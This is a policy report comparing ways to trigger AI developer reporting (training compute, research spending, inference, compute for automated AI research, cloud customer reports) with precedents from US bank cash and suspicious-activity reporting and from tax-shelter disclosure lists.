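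The company that serves a model has the records needed to total its inference computation, because it usually charges by the token. It can forecast the total but learns the actual figure only as people use the model. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can also run it on their own machines, and no company will have a record of that use. An inference total is more useful as a required part of a developer's report than as the trigger for a report.

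### Computation spent on automating AI research

AI companies use their models to write code, plan experiments and analyse results when developing new models. The worry is that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, which *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. A training threshold does not detect such work, because the research models' reasoning is inference and their experiments are mostly small runs, and neither usually counts towards the final model's total.

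The research can even make the threshold less effective. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine that a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. A law could cover the successor because the first model helped design it, but officials would then have to judge how much that model and the human researchers had each contributed.

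In November 2026, California's reviewers recommended quarterly reports disclosing how much computation developers use to automate AI development. CalMatters reported that the recommendations would also let the state limit that use. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom's administration has drafted legislation to expand the state's AI safety rules, and he wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the recommendations, but Wiblin points out that the parts he named did not include a limit on automated research. The legislature could adopt the disclosure without the limit.

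The main difficulty is deciding what to count. Suppose AI agents use 10^23 operations to plan and analyse a set of experiments, and the experiments themselves use 10^25. A company that counted only the agents' own work would disclose about 1% of the computation. Whether companies report an amount or a share also matters. A company that devotes 10% of its million chips to automated research uses 100,000, while one that devotes 60% of its 50,000 chips uses 30,000. The second company looks more worrying by share and the first by amount, which is a good reason to require both figures.

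In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research into greater capabilities, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, such as safety work. The rest runs safeguards or stands idle. Because they want to slow AI progress by moving computing power away from capabilities research, they also discuss at length how companies might cheat.

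The obvious way to do this is to relabel research. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the definition by changing a name. If the company in the example relabelled a sixteenth of its capabilities research as the other research category, that category would double to 8%, while capabilities research would fall only to 60%. To the public, the company would appear to have doubled its safety work.

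*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the proposal, would have companies log each job's chip-hours, along with details such as its type and the model involved. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that further checks could reduce the error to about 6%. Weaker verification could be enough if the state only wanted to know whether automated research was growing quickly. Companies would file after each quarter, so officials might not learn of a rapid change until three months later.

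### Reports by cloud companies about their customers

Cloud companies can use their records to identify AI developers, as well as to confirm a total that a developer has declared. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require cloud companies to report which customers use their machines for advanced AI development. Such a report could arrive before the work begins, because large customers reserve chips in advance.

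The Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024, separately from its later plan for reports by developers and cluster owners. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any whose use of the companies' machines could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Commerce would have set the technical conditions a model had to meet to count.

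The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require reports about AI training. The identity checks kept part of their legal basis because they were also based on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

Even if finalized, the rule would have missed most of the leading American developers because it applied only to foreign customers. An American company could have rented the same chips for the same run without a report. The California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, had no such limit in its amended version. It would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to keep written procedures for customers who used enough computation to train a covered model.

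Reports from cloud companies would miss developers that own their data centres, and developers that rent can divide a run or a series of training stages among several suppliers. If a developer buys 4 × 10^25 operations from each of three cloud companies, it uses 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but none of the three sees a customer above 10^26. A lower threshold for cloud companies would catch this developer, but it would also produce many more reports about ordinary customers. Ansari notes that reporting on inference would be harder still because a cloud company would have to deal with huge numbers of small, automated requests.

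### How the triggers compare

Lawmakers can combine triggers, as Anthropic does in its proposal, but coverage depends on whether a developer has to meet every condition or only one. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on a research budget of $200 million, and another spends $3 billion but keeps every run below 10^26. A law that requires both a run above 10^26 and spending above $1 billion covers neither company, while a law that requires only one of them covers both, along with more companies that pose little risk.

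| Trigger | When it can be known | Who holds the data | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before the run, as an estimate | Developer; cloud company in part | Low | Efficient models; inference; automated research |
| Company's research spending | Before the year as a budget, afterwards from accounts | Developer and its auditors | Low, apart from separating AI research from other work | Small companies and cheap methods; does not show when a run happens |
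| Tested capability | Partway through training at the earliest, more reliably afterwards | Whoever runs the tests | High, since each model needs expert testing | Models nobody submits; untested dangers; developers cannot predict a secret limit |
| Computation for running models | While people use the model | Company that serves the model | Low for totals, high for individual tasks | Small but dangerous uses; models on private machines |
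| Computation for automating AI research | After each quarter, or earlier from plans | Developer; cloud company in part | Moderate to high, because auditors must check the categories | Relabelled work; rapid changes between reports |
| Cloud companies' customer reports | When the customer reserves or uses the chips | Cloud company | Moderate, spread over many customers | Developers with their own data centres; runs divided among suppliers; domestic customers under the 2024 proposal |

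## What finance shows about fixed amounts and suspicion reports

American banks must file two main kinds of report about their customers' money, one when a cash transaction exceeds a fixed amount and one when the bank suspects wrongdoing. Both requirements have existed long enough to show how the effects of a fixed threshold change over time, how people evade the threshold, and what happens when the penalty for missing a suspicious case is high.

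### The $10,000 cash report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 directed the US Treasury to collect reports that would be highly useful to law enforcement, but did not set the amount of cash that would trigger one. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. Banks, casinos and businesses such as money transmitters must file a currency transaction report when someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The report names the person who handled the cash and the person it was for, and is not an accusation against either. Police and tax investigators can search the reports in a database run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

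The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. With 3% inflation a year since then, the equivalent in 2026 would be about $80,000. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Institutions filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. For 2025, Orrick (2026) cites about 21.5 million, from a letter by two members of Congress.

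Investigators open few of these reports. By the end of 2023, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million reports that institutions had filed since 2014. The share was 7.6% for the 2014 reports, which had been available for nine years. These figures are rough, because they include every report in a bulk download of thousands but exclude reports that investigators read only as summaries in the search results.

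The low share is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because investigators mostly search the database for a suspect's name, as they would a telephone directory, and a directory can be useful even if people look up few of its entries. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies had used the reports in the previous three years, and 76% thought a higher threshold would harm their work. However, 90% also said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

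The amount of cash is also a poor predictor of which reports investigators will want. In 2023 they opened about 3.4% of reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut that year's filings by 65%. Most of the excluded reports went unread, but they included more than half of those that investigators opened.

Many reports concern ordinary shops and restaurants that take a lot of cash. Banks may exempt some regular business customers, but large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing. FinCEN's figures imply that a report costs about $3.40 to file, while some banks put the cost between $10 and $81. At those rates, the 20.9 million reports filed in 2023 would have cost between about $71 million and $1.7 billion in total.

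### Why the amount has not moved

The Treasury could have changed the amount by regulation at any time. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required it to review the threshold and report to Congress by January 2022, but it had not done so by July 2024. Banks wanted a higher amount and most law enforcement agencies opposed an increase, so leaving the threshold unchanged was the easiest choice.

Pressure for a change has grown since. The U.S. Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), a bill from nine Republican senators, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and require an inflation adjustment every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). In March 2026, a House committee sent the full House a bill on the same thresholds, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 1799* (2026). In July, FinCEN's director told lawmakers from both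 parties that the Treasury might raise the thresholds, although its pending rule proposal did not include this, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was moving towards relaxing the requirements, according to Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) adds that the Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer. The general threshold was still $10,000 that month, 54 years after the Treasury set it.

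FinCEN has lowered the amount much faster in particular places. In April 2025 it ordered money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, in 30 postal areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200 (FinCEN, 2025). Its September 2026 order starts at $1,000 and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). Such an order lasts at most 180 days, so FinCEN has to decide regularly whether to renew it.

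### Splitting deposits to stay below the amount

People who know a reporting threshold can keep their transactions below it. A customer with $27,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of three days, or at each of three banks. Since 1987, institutions have had to add up the cash transactions they know a person made in one day, but this doesn't cover deposits on different days or at different banks. Only the bank has a duty to report, and when the customer splits the cash this way, neither of them breaks the reporting rule.

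In 1986, Congress made it an offence to break up a transaction to evade the reporting requirement, a practice called structuring. The law did not make clear whether offenders had to know that structuring was illegal.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered that question in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf had lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without reporting it. It provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. After learning that banks also had to report large cash payments, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The government did not claim that the money came from crime.

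Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and tried to avoid them, but said he did not know this was illegal. The penalty applied to anyone "willfully violating" the law, and the Court held, five to four, that this wording required prosecutors to prove he knew structuring was unlawful. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people may split deposits for harmless reasons, such as a fear of burglars. She gave the example of a shop owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The decision was a mild surprise, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), because ten of the eleven appeals courts that had considered the question had sided with the government.

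Congress reversed the result within nine months. An amendment that took effect on 23 September 1994 removed the requirement of wilfulness for structuring, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033*. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. The defendant must still have known about the report but need not have known that evading it was a crime, so Ginsburg's shop owner would now be guilty. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum prison sentence as five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

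Structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report, is an offence, and this makes the cash threshold more useful than it looks from the number of reports opened. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring every year from 2019 to 2023. Many officials told GAO that criminals are easier to notice when they try to avoid the cash report. A fixed threshold can therefore expose people who never exceed it, if someone else sees what they are doing and reports it.

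### Suspicious activity reports

That second report is the suspicious activity report, which banks have filed since 1996. It has a threshold too, normally $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money services businesses, but the amount alone does not trigger it. A bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade a reporting rule. The broadest ground for filing is that the transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

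The words "reason to suspect" mean that a bank can break the rule even if none of its staff were suspicious. The test also depends on the customer. A $6,000 cash deposit is normal for a restaurant but may need explaining from a student with no job. A bank that knows its customers can make such comparisons, though a written rule could hardly list them all.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that the authorities left "suspicion" vague on purpose. Because it is vague, money launderers cannot find out exactly which conduct to avoid, and banks have to keep learning how launderers work.

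A vague test is risky for banks because they will report some innocent people. Takáts mentions Bob Dole, a former Senate leader and presidential candidate, whom a bank wrongly reported for money laundering. Federal law therefore protects banks and their employees from civil liability to customers for filing a report. Because of this protection, a bank loses little more than staff time when a report is mistaken, so it has less reason to keep quiet when it is unsure. The law also forbids banks and their employees to tell the customer about the report.

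### Lists of red flags

FinCEN helps banks judge what is suspicious by publishing red flags, which are warning signs of particular crimes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, does the same internationally. In 2023, for example, FinCEN issued an alert about criminals who befriend people online and persuade them to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. One of the alert's red flags is a customer with no history of using cryptocurrency who suddenly tries to buy a large amount. A 2020 FATF list includes cryptocurrency payments split to stay below reporting thresholds.

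Unlike a match in a catalogue, a match on a red-flag list does not by itself require a report. Banks must weigh the flag together with everything else they know about the customer, and they do not have to report if there is an innocent explanation. The lists draw attention to known patterns, but banks must also report transactions that are suspicious for reasons no list mentions.

Such a list creates no new duty, so FinCEN can publish one quickly and with little harm if some entries are poor. In its alerts, FinCEN also asks banks to include a particular phrase in any related report. It can then search for the phrase to see how a scheme is spreading, and use what it learns in the next alert.

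Making a pattern reportable in every case is much harder. In October 2023 FinCEN proposed that financial institutions report international transactions involving cryptocurrency mixing, which hides where the money came from. Its definition of mixing included single-use digital wallets and deliberate payment delays, among other techniques. Many critics argued that this was too broad, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026). The proposal never became binding, and FinCEN withdrew it in October 2026, citing the administration's deregulatory policy. Banks must still report mixing that they find suspicious.

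A bank that can explain a red flag may still file a report if it fears that an inspector will disagree. American Banker's *Senate Republicans propose raising SAR threshold to $30K* noted that FinCEN issued guidance in October 2025 to ease the burden of these reports. Under the guidance, a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a report, and banks need not document every decision not to file. Critics think needless filing is widespread. Anthony (2026), testifying to Congress for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, criticised reports that banks file because a transaction was below $10,000 or because they were unsure where a customer's money came from.

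### Why fear of fines produces too many reports

Takáts built a mathematical model of how this happens. It rests on four assumptions:

1. A bank that examines a transaction sees an imperfect sign of whether it is laundering.
2. The bank can tell the government only that a transaction is suspicious, and not how suspicious it is.
3. The government uses the reports to decide what to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a lawful transaction.

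The bank will therefore file a report whenever filing costs less than the fine it can expect for staying silent:

c < q × I × F

Here c is the cost of filing, q is the probability that the transaction is laundering given what the bank has seen, I is the probability that the government uncovers laundering when there is no report, and F is the fine.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's sign is right 90% of the time.

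| What the bank sees | Laundering | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Looks ordinary | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, one report in twelve concerns laundering, and the government knows which transactions to investigate. Suppose each report costs the bank $50 and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. About 0.11% of the transactions that look ordinary are laundering. With a fine of $3 million, the bank can expect to lose about $34 by not reporting one of them, which is less than the cost of a report, so it doesn't report them. With a fine of $6 million, the expected loss rises to $67, and the bank reports all 10,000 transactions.

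The government now receives all 100 cases of laundering instead of 90, but only one report in a hundred concerns laundering. It already knew that one transaction in a hundred was laundering, so it learns nothing from the reports. In the model, prosecutions fall to the level they would have if banks did not monitor their customers. Very low fines also fail, because banks then do not monitor their customers. As the fine increases, prosecutions therefore rise at first and later fall.

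The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime more thoroughly, so a bank that fails to report it is more likely to be caught. If the chance of detection doubles to 2%, a $3 million fine has the same effect as the $6 million fine did before. Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a $30 fee would raise the cost of filing to $80 and stop the bank from reporting ordinary transactions, even with the higher fine. The bank would still report suspicious transactions, because failing to report one has an expected cost of $5,000.

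The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts found that FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed annually grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these trends do not prove that the extra reports caused the decline. Investigators' priorities changed after the September 2001 attacks, and the prosecution count includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so it leaves out cases in which reports helped to convict someone of a more serious crime.

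Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most countries reporting increased and the quality of the information fell, but that the Netherlands avoided this problem. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This could still fit Takáts's model if Italian banks had previously reported too little. Pressure on banks therefore does not always make reports less informative, and its effect depends partly on how much the banks were already reporting.

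American institutions filed about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to the letter that Orrick cites, or roughly 19,000 every working day. Tax investigators defend the reporting system. In their cases from 2023 to 2025 that used bank reports of either kind, 98% of prosecutions ended in conviction, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. The reports are common in successful cases, but the conviction rate doesn't show how many would have failed without them.

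FinCEN now seems to accept part of Takáts's argument. A rule it proposed in April 2026 acknowledges that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Under the rule, inspectors would look at whether a bank's system works as a whole. If banks trusted inspectors to do this, they would have less reason to report ordinary transactions.

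### What carries over to training runs

Too many reports would be a much smaller problem for an AI regulator than for a financial one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. American financial institutions file that many cash reports about every four minutes, averaged over the year. An open duty to report anything suspicious could still overwhelm officials if it covered the many small experiments that developers run.

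Inflation took 51 years to reduce the value of the $10,000 threshold by a factor of about seven. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute threshold would become outdated by the same factor in less than two years. The Treasury had the power to change its threshold but did not, so giving a regulator that power is not enough. A compute threshold could have an expiry date, which would force a decision on whether to change it. Indexing it automatically would be harder than indexing a cash threshold, because there is an official measure of inflation but no agreed measure of training efficiency. Temporary orders like those at the Mexican border might work better. A regulator could lower the threshold for six months for one kind of model, such as those trained on biological data, and then review the results.

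Takáts's case for lower fines does not apply to developers that report on themselves. He assumes that banks report honestly on other people's crimes and that their only expense in filing is staff time. A developer knows how much computation it has used, but reporting it may bring questions, delay and new obligations. Suppose a report would cost a developer $10 million in delay, and the government has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported run. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to make reporting cheaper, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

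Cloud companies that report on their customers are in much the same position as banks. They see how many chips a customer rents, but usually not what the customer is training. If they faced heavy fines for missing a dangerous run and none for needless reports, they would have good reason to report every large customer. They would also need protection from customers' lawsuits, as banks do. A developer reporting on itself would not have to worry about such lawsuits, and would care more about whether officials could use its report against it.

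A structuring offence for training runs would need to be limited to developers who intend to avoid a report. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations because the model is good enough has not evaded the rule, just as someone who needs only $9,500 may withdraw that amount. Developers also divide training into stages for technical reasons, so prosecutors would probably need internal messages to prove intention. Ignorance of the law, which decided Ratzlaf's case, would be a less plausible defence for a company with its own lawyers. Rules that add related computation together apply regardless of intention, and the offence would mainly be useful where those rules left a gap. Prosecutors would also have to find out that a developer had split its training. Bank staff can notice repeated deposits of $9,000, but when a developer trains in its own data centre, often only its employees can see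 what it is doing.

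## What tax disclosure shows about lists of known schemes

Since 2000 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept a list of tax schemes that taxpayers and their advisers must report. This list is the closest precedent for a catalogue of training patterns. A tax return usually shows only the result of a scheme, such as a large deduction, and by the time an auditor finds it, the promoter may have sold the same scheme to hundreds of clients. Governments therefore want to learn about schemes early enough to audit the users or change the law. The United Kingdom and the European Union have the same aim but rely on hallmarks, which are features that make a scheme reportable, so their experience shows what a government gains and loses by not naming schemes one at a time.

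### How the American list works

The first rules covered only corporations, which had to attach a statement to their tax returns if they used a listed scheme, or one "substantially similar" to it, and expected to save more than a set amount of tax (Tax Notes, *U.S. IRS Temporary and Proposed Regulations Require Corporations to Disclose Tax Shelters*). The current rule, Treasury Regulation 1.6011-4, also applies to individuals and has five categories of reportable transaction.

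| Category | What makes a transaction reportable |
|---|---|
| Listed transaction | It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a type that the IRS has identified as tax avoidance |
| Transaction of interest | It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a type that the IRS suspects but cannot yet judge |
| Confidential transaction | An adviser who charges at least a minimum fee forbids the client to reveal how the tax plan works |
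| Transaction with contractual protection | The client can get the fee back if the tax benefit fails |
| Loss transaction | The taxpayer claims a loss above a fixed amount, such as $10 million in one year for a corporation |

The regulation therefore combines a catalogue with hallmarks and fixed amounts, but has no catch-all clause for schemes that merely look suspicious. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) contains two more categories, which the Treasury later dropped. One covered large differences between a company's accounts and its tax return, and the other assets the taxpayer held only briefly.

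The remaining American hallmarks depend on the contract's terms, so an adviser can avoid them by leaving out the confidentiality clause and the promise of a refund. The loss category does not cover schemes that produce a deduction for a gift to charity, because such a gift is not a loss under the rule. Many schemes therefore become reportable only when the IRS lists them.

Listing a scheme does not ban it. Under the regulation, as reproduced by Tax Notes, a transaction's reportable status does not affect whether the taxpayer's treatment of it is proper. A court may later find a listed scheme lawful or an unlisted one unlawful.

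In 2007, the IRS added a category called transactions of interest, for schemes that might be tax avoidance but about which it had too little information to decide. Reports would supply that information. The IRS could then drop the entry or turn it into a listed transaction, as Tax Notes' *IRS Proposed Regs Provide Guidance on Disclosure of Reportable Transactions Rules* explains. Commentators asked for advance notice of new entries, but the IRS refused to promise it and said it would decide case by case whether to ask for comments.

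### Copies of a listed scheme

The regulation also covers transactions "substantially similar" to a listed one, so that a promoter cannot escape an entry by changing a detail. A transaction meets this test if the taxpayer expects the same or similar tax consequences and either the facts or the tax strategy are similar. The phrase "must be broadly construed in favor of disclosure", and a lawyer's opinion that the scheme is legal makes no difference.

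Suppose an entry describes a partnership that has the right to stop development on its land valued at an inflated price, then gives that right to a charity. A promoter instead has the partnership give away the land itself. The investors still get a deduction many times larger than what they paid, by the same method, so they would almost certainly have to report the transaction.

The phrase removes some of the certainty that a list normally provides. A taxpayer with an unusual but honest transaction has to judge how similar it is to each entry. The regulation allows anyone in doubt to file a protective disclosure, which reports the transaction without conceding that the rule applies. Filing one is sensible for the individual taxpayer, but these disclosures can fill the files with harmless cases, much as banks that fear fines file suspicious activity reports on harmless transactions.

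### Past use and penalties

A new entry also applies to taxpayers who have already used the scheme. They must report it, normally within 90 days, if the IRS can still assess more tax for the year they used it. Suppose an investor used a scheme on a 2014 tax return filed in April 2015. The IRS normally has three years from filing to assess more tax, so it has until April 2018. If it lists the scheme in December 2016, the investor must report it by March 2017, even though no one had to report it when the investor filed.

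This duty makes a slow list less harmful, because the IRS can still get information about recent deals made before the listing, though normally not about deals from tax years that have already closed. Reporting past use also depends on people who may have thought the matter was finished, and some of them may not know that the IRS has added an entry.

Section 6707A of the tax code penalizes taxpayers who fail to report a transaction 75% of the tax it appeared to save. The maximum penalty is $200,000 for a listed transaction, or $100,000 if the taxpayer is an individual. For other reportable transactions, it is $50,000, or $10,000 for an individual. An individual who saved $120,000 through an unreported listed transaction would owe a $90,000 penalty on top of any tax due. The IRS also gets extra time to assess the tax if a taxpayer fails to report a listed transaction.

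Advisers must file their own reports and keep lists of the clients who used the scheme. An adviser who does not report a listed transaction owes $200,000 or half of the income from the advice, whichever is higher. If the failure was intentional, the half rises to three quarters. On $2 million in fees, the penalty would be $1 million, or $1.5 million for an intentional failure. Because both advisers and clients must report, the IRS can find a client through the adviser or an adviser through one client, but only if at least one of them files.

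### Syndicated conservation easements

A conservation easement is a permanent restriction on developing a piece of land. A landowner who donates one to a charity can deduct the value the land loses. In the syndicated version, a promoter puts land into a partnership, finds an appraiser who claims the land would be worth far more if developed, and sells shares to investors. The partnership donates the easement, and the investors divide the deduction. IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel blamed "grossly inflated appraisals", according to Journal of Accountancy's *Final regs target syndicated conservation easement transactions* (2024).

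Suppose an investor pays $100,000 and receives a $400,000 deduction. At the top federal income tax rate in 2016, 39.6%, the deduction saves $158,400, so the investor gains $58,400 even if the land never earns anything.

The IRS listed these deals in Notice 2017-10, which Temple Law School's *IRS and Treasury Issue Final Syndicated Conservation Easement Regulations* (2025) dates to 23 December 2016. The listing covered deals whose promotional material offered a deduction of at least 2.5 times the investment. At a 39.6% tax rate, a deduction of exactly 2.5 times the investment returns 99 cents for each dollar invested. The drafters had therefore set the threshold almost exactly where an investor could begin to profit from the federal tax saving alone, so a promoter who stayed below it would have had little to offer investors.

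The notice covered deals going back to 1 January 2010. The listing delay was just under seven years from that date, or longer if promoters started earlier.

Sales continued after the listing. IRS figures put the deductions at about $6 billion for 2016 and about $9 billion for 2018. Investors who filed the form obeyed the reporting rule and could still claim the deduction until an auditor rejected it. The IRS learned which returns to examine, but it also needed enough auditors, appraisers and lawyers to challenge them, which a reporting rule could not provide.

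### The courts require public comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before the rule can bind anyone. The IRS had instead added entries to its list by publishing notices that took effect at once. This was faster, but it left every entry open to the same legal objection, that the IRS had skipped these steps.

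A case about a different scheme settled the matter in one part of the country. Notice 2007-83 had listed certain employee-benefit trusts that hold life insurance policies with a cash value. In 2019 the IRS penalised Mann Construction, a Michigan company, and its owners for not reporting such a trust, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Mann Construction, Inc. et al v. United States of America et al* (2023). They paid and sued to get the money back.

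The government argued that Congress had known how the IRS listed schemes when it created the penalties, and had in effect approved the method. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, disagreed in March 2022. *Mann Construction, Inc. v. United States* (2023), a later opinion in the same dispute, restates the holding that the notice was a legislative rule, meaning one that creates new legal duties, and that Congress had not exempted it from public comment. The court did not need to decide whether the trust was abusive.

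The easement entry, Notice 2017-10, was open to the same challenge. In a suit over the notice, the government admitted that the IRS had skipped public comment and that the *Mann* analysis appeared to apply equally, according to a court filing that Tax Notes published. In November 2022 the US Tax Court, which hears tax disputes nationwide, ruled against the notice in *Green Valley Investors v. Commissioner* and barred penalties that depended on it.

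The IRS proposed a replacement regulation the next month. Greenberg Traurig's *IRS Issues Final Regulations for Syndicated Conservation Easement Transactions* (2024) describes the final version, issued on 8 October 2024, as a response to these taxpayer victories.

| Date | Event | Time since January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Earliest deals that the notice covered | – |
| December 2016 | Notice 2017-10 lists the scheme | 7 years |
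| November 2022 | Tax Court rejects the notice | 12 years 10 months |
| December 2022 | IRS proposes a regulation, and Congress restricts the deduction | 12 years 11 months |
| October 2024 | Final regulation | 14 years 9 months |

By the time the list had a legally secure entry, Congress had already disallowed most such deductions for new deals, so the regulation was mainly useful for older ones. EY (2024) explains that participants had to report deals from tax years that were still open, unless they had already reported them under the notice. Participants who had ignored the invalid notice could therefore avoid reporting if the relevant tax years had closed in the meantime.

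Public comment accounts for only 22 months of the delay. If the IRS had proposed a regulation in December 2016 instead of issuing a notice, and the procedure had taken as long, the entry would have been secure by October 2018. The notice listed the scheme almost two years sooner than that, but the entry became secure six years later. The IRS had also taken seven years to issue the notice, even though it believed at the time that it could list a scheme almost immediately.

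The regulation also left disputes over the deductions themselves to the courts. In easement cases since then, the Tax Court has continued to examine what the land was worth, and has often allowed only a small part of the claimed value. The IRS has to prove much more in such a case than it does to list a transaction, and each trial can take years.

### Micro-captive insurance

The IRS's provisional category ran into the same difficulty. A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Tax law lets a small captive pay tax only on its investment income, while the business deducts the premiums. Some owners used this to move profit out of a taxable business by paying high premiums for cover they hardly needed. In Notice 2016-66, issued in November 2016, the IRS classified such arrangements as transactions of interest.

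CIC Services, a Tennessee company that advises captive insurers, sued over the reporting rule before the IRS had penalised it. The government relied on the Anti-Injunction Act, which generally bars suits to stop the collection of a tax. It argued that CIC had to break the rule, pay the penalty and then sue for a refund. In May 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed, reasoning that CIC was challenging the duty to report and the costs of complying, not a tax. The Court also noted that wilful violations were a crime, so CIC would have had to risk prosecution to sue the way the government wanted.

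Tax Controversy 360's *Sixth Circuit Sides with Taxpayer in APA Challenge to Reportable Transaction Regime* (2022) describes the decision as allowing challenges to the reporting rules before they are enforced. An adviser can now go to court soon after the IRS adds an entry to its list. This may resolve uncertainty about the entry earlier, but a court can also strike down the entry before the IRS has received many reports.

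A district court in Tennessee ruled for CIC on 21 March 2022, according to KPMG's *Unilateral IRS Rulemaking Obsolete* (2022). Tax Notes reported that the judge faulted the IRS for the lack of public comment and for not satisfactorily explaining why micro-captives might be used for tax avoidance, and vacated the whole notice.

The ruling showed why it is difficult to list a transaction on suspicion. The IRS uses the "transaction of interest" category when it lacks information, but it must still show a court some evidence for its suspicion. A few audited cases or a study of premiums and claims might have been enough, but the IRS had put too little evidence in the official record.

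In January 2025 the IRS replaced the notice with a regulation that sorts micro-captives by measurable features. A micro-captive is a listed transaction only if, among other things, it has paid out less than 30% of its premiums in claims over ten years and has lent money back to its owners or their businesses on favourable terms. One that pays out less than 60%, or makes such loans, may be a transaction of interest. The new test is more predictable than the old one, but it also covers captives that had few claims by luck. Advisers and their clients went to court again.

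### Hallmarks in the United Kingdom

The UK introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime, known as DOTAS, in 2004. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, wanted to find out quickly which schemes promoters were marketing and who was buying them. It does not have to recognise a scheme first. According to HMRC's *Section 7* (2020), the process has four steps:

1. The promoter compares the scheme with the hallmarks in the regulations.
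2. If the scheme matches one, the promoter explains to HMRC how it works within five days of first marketing it.
3. HMRC issues a scheme reference number, which the promoter passes on to every client.
4. Each client puts the number on the tax return every year, and since 2011 promoters have also had to send HMRC the clients' details.

HMRC gives each scheme a single number, however many people use it, so it can count a scheme's users or open enquiries into all of them. The number does not mean that HMRC has approved the scheme.

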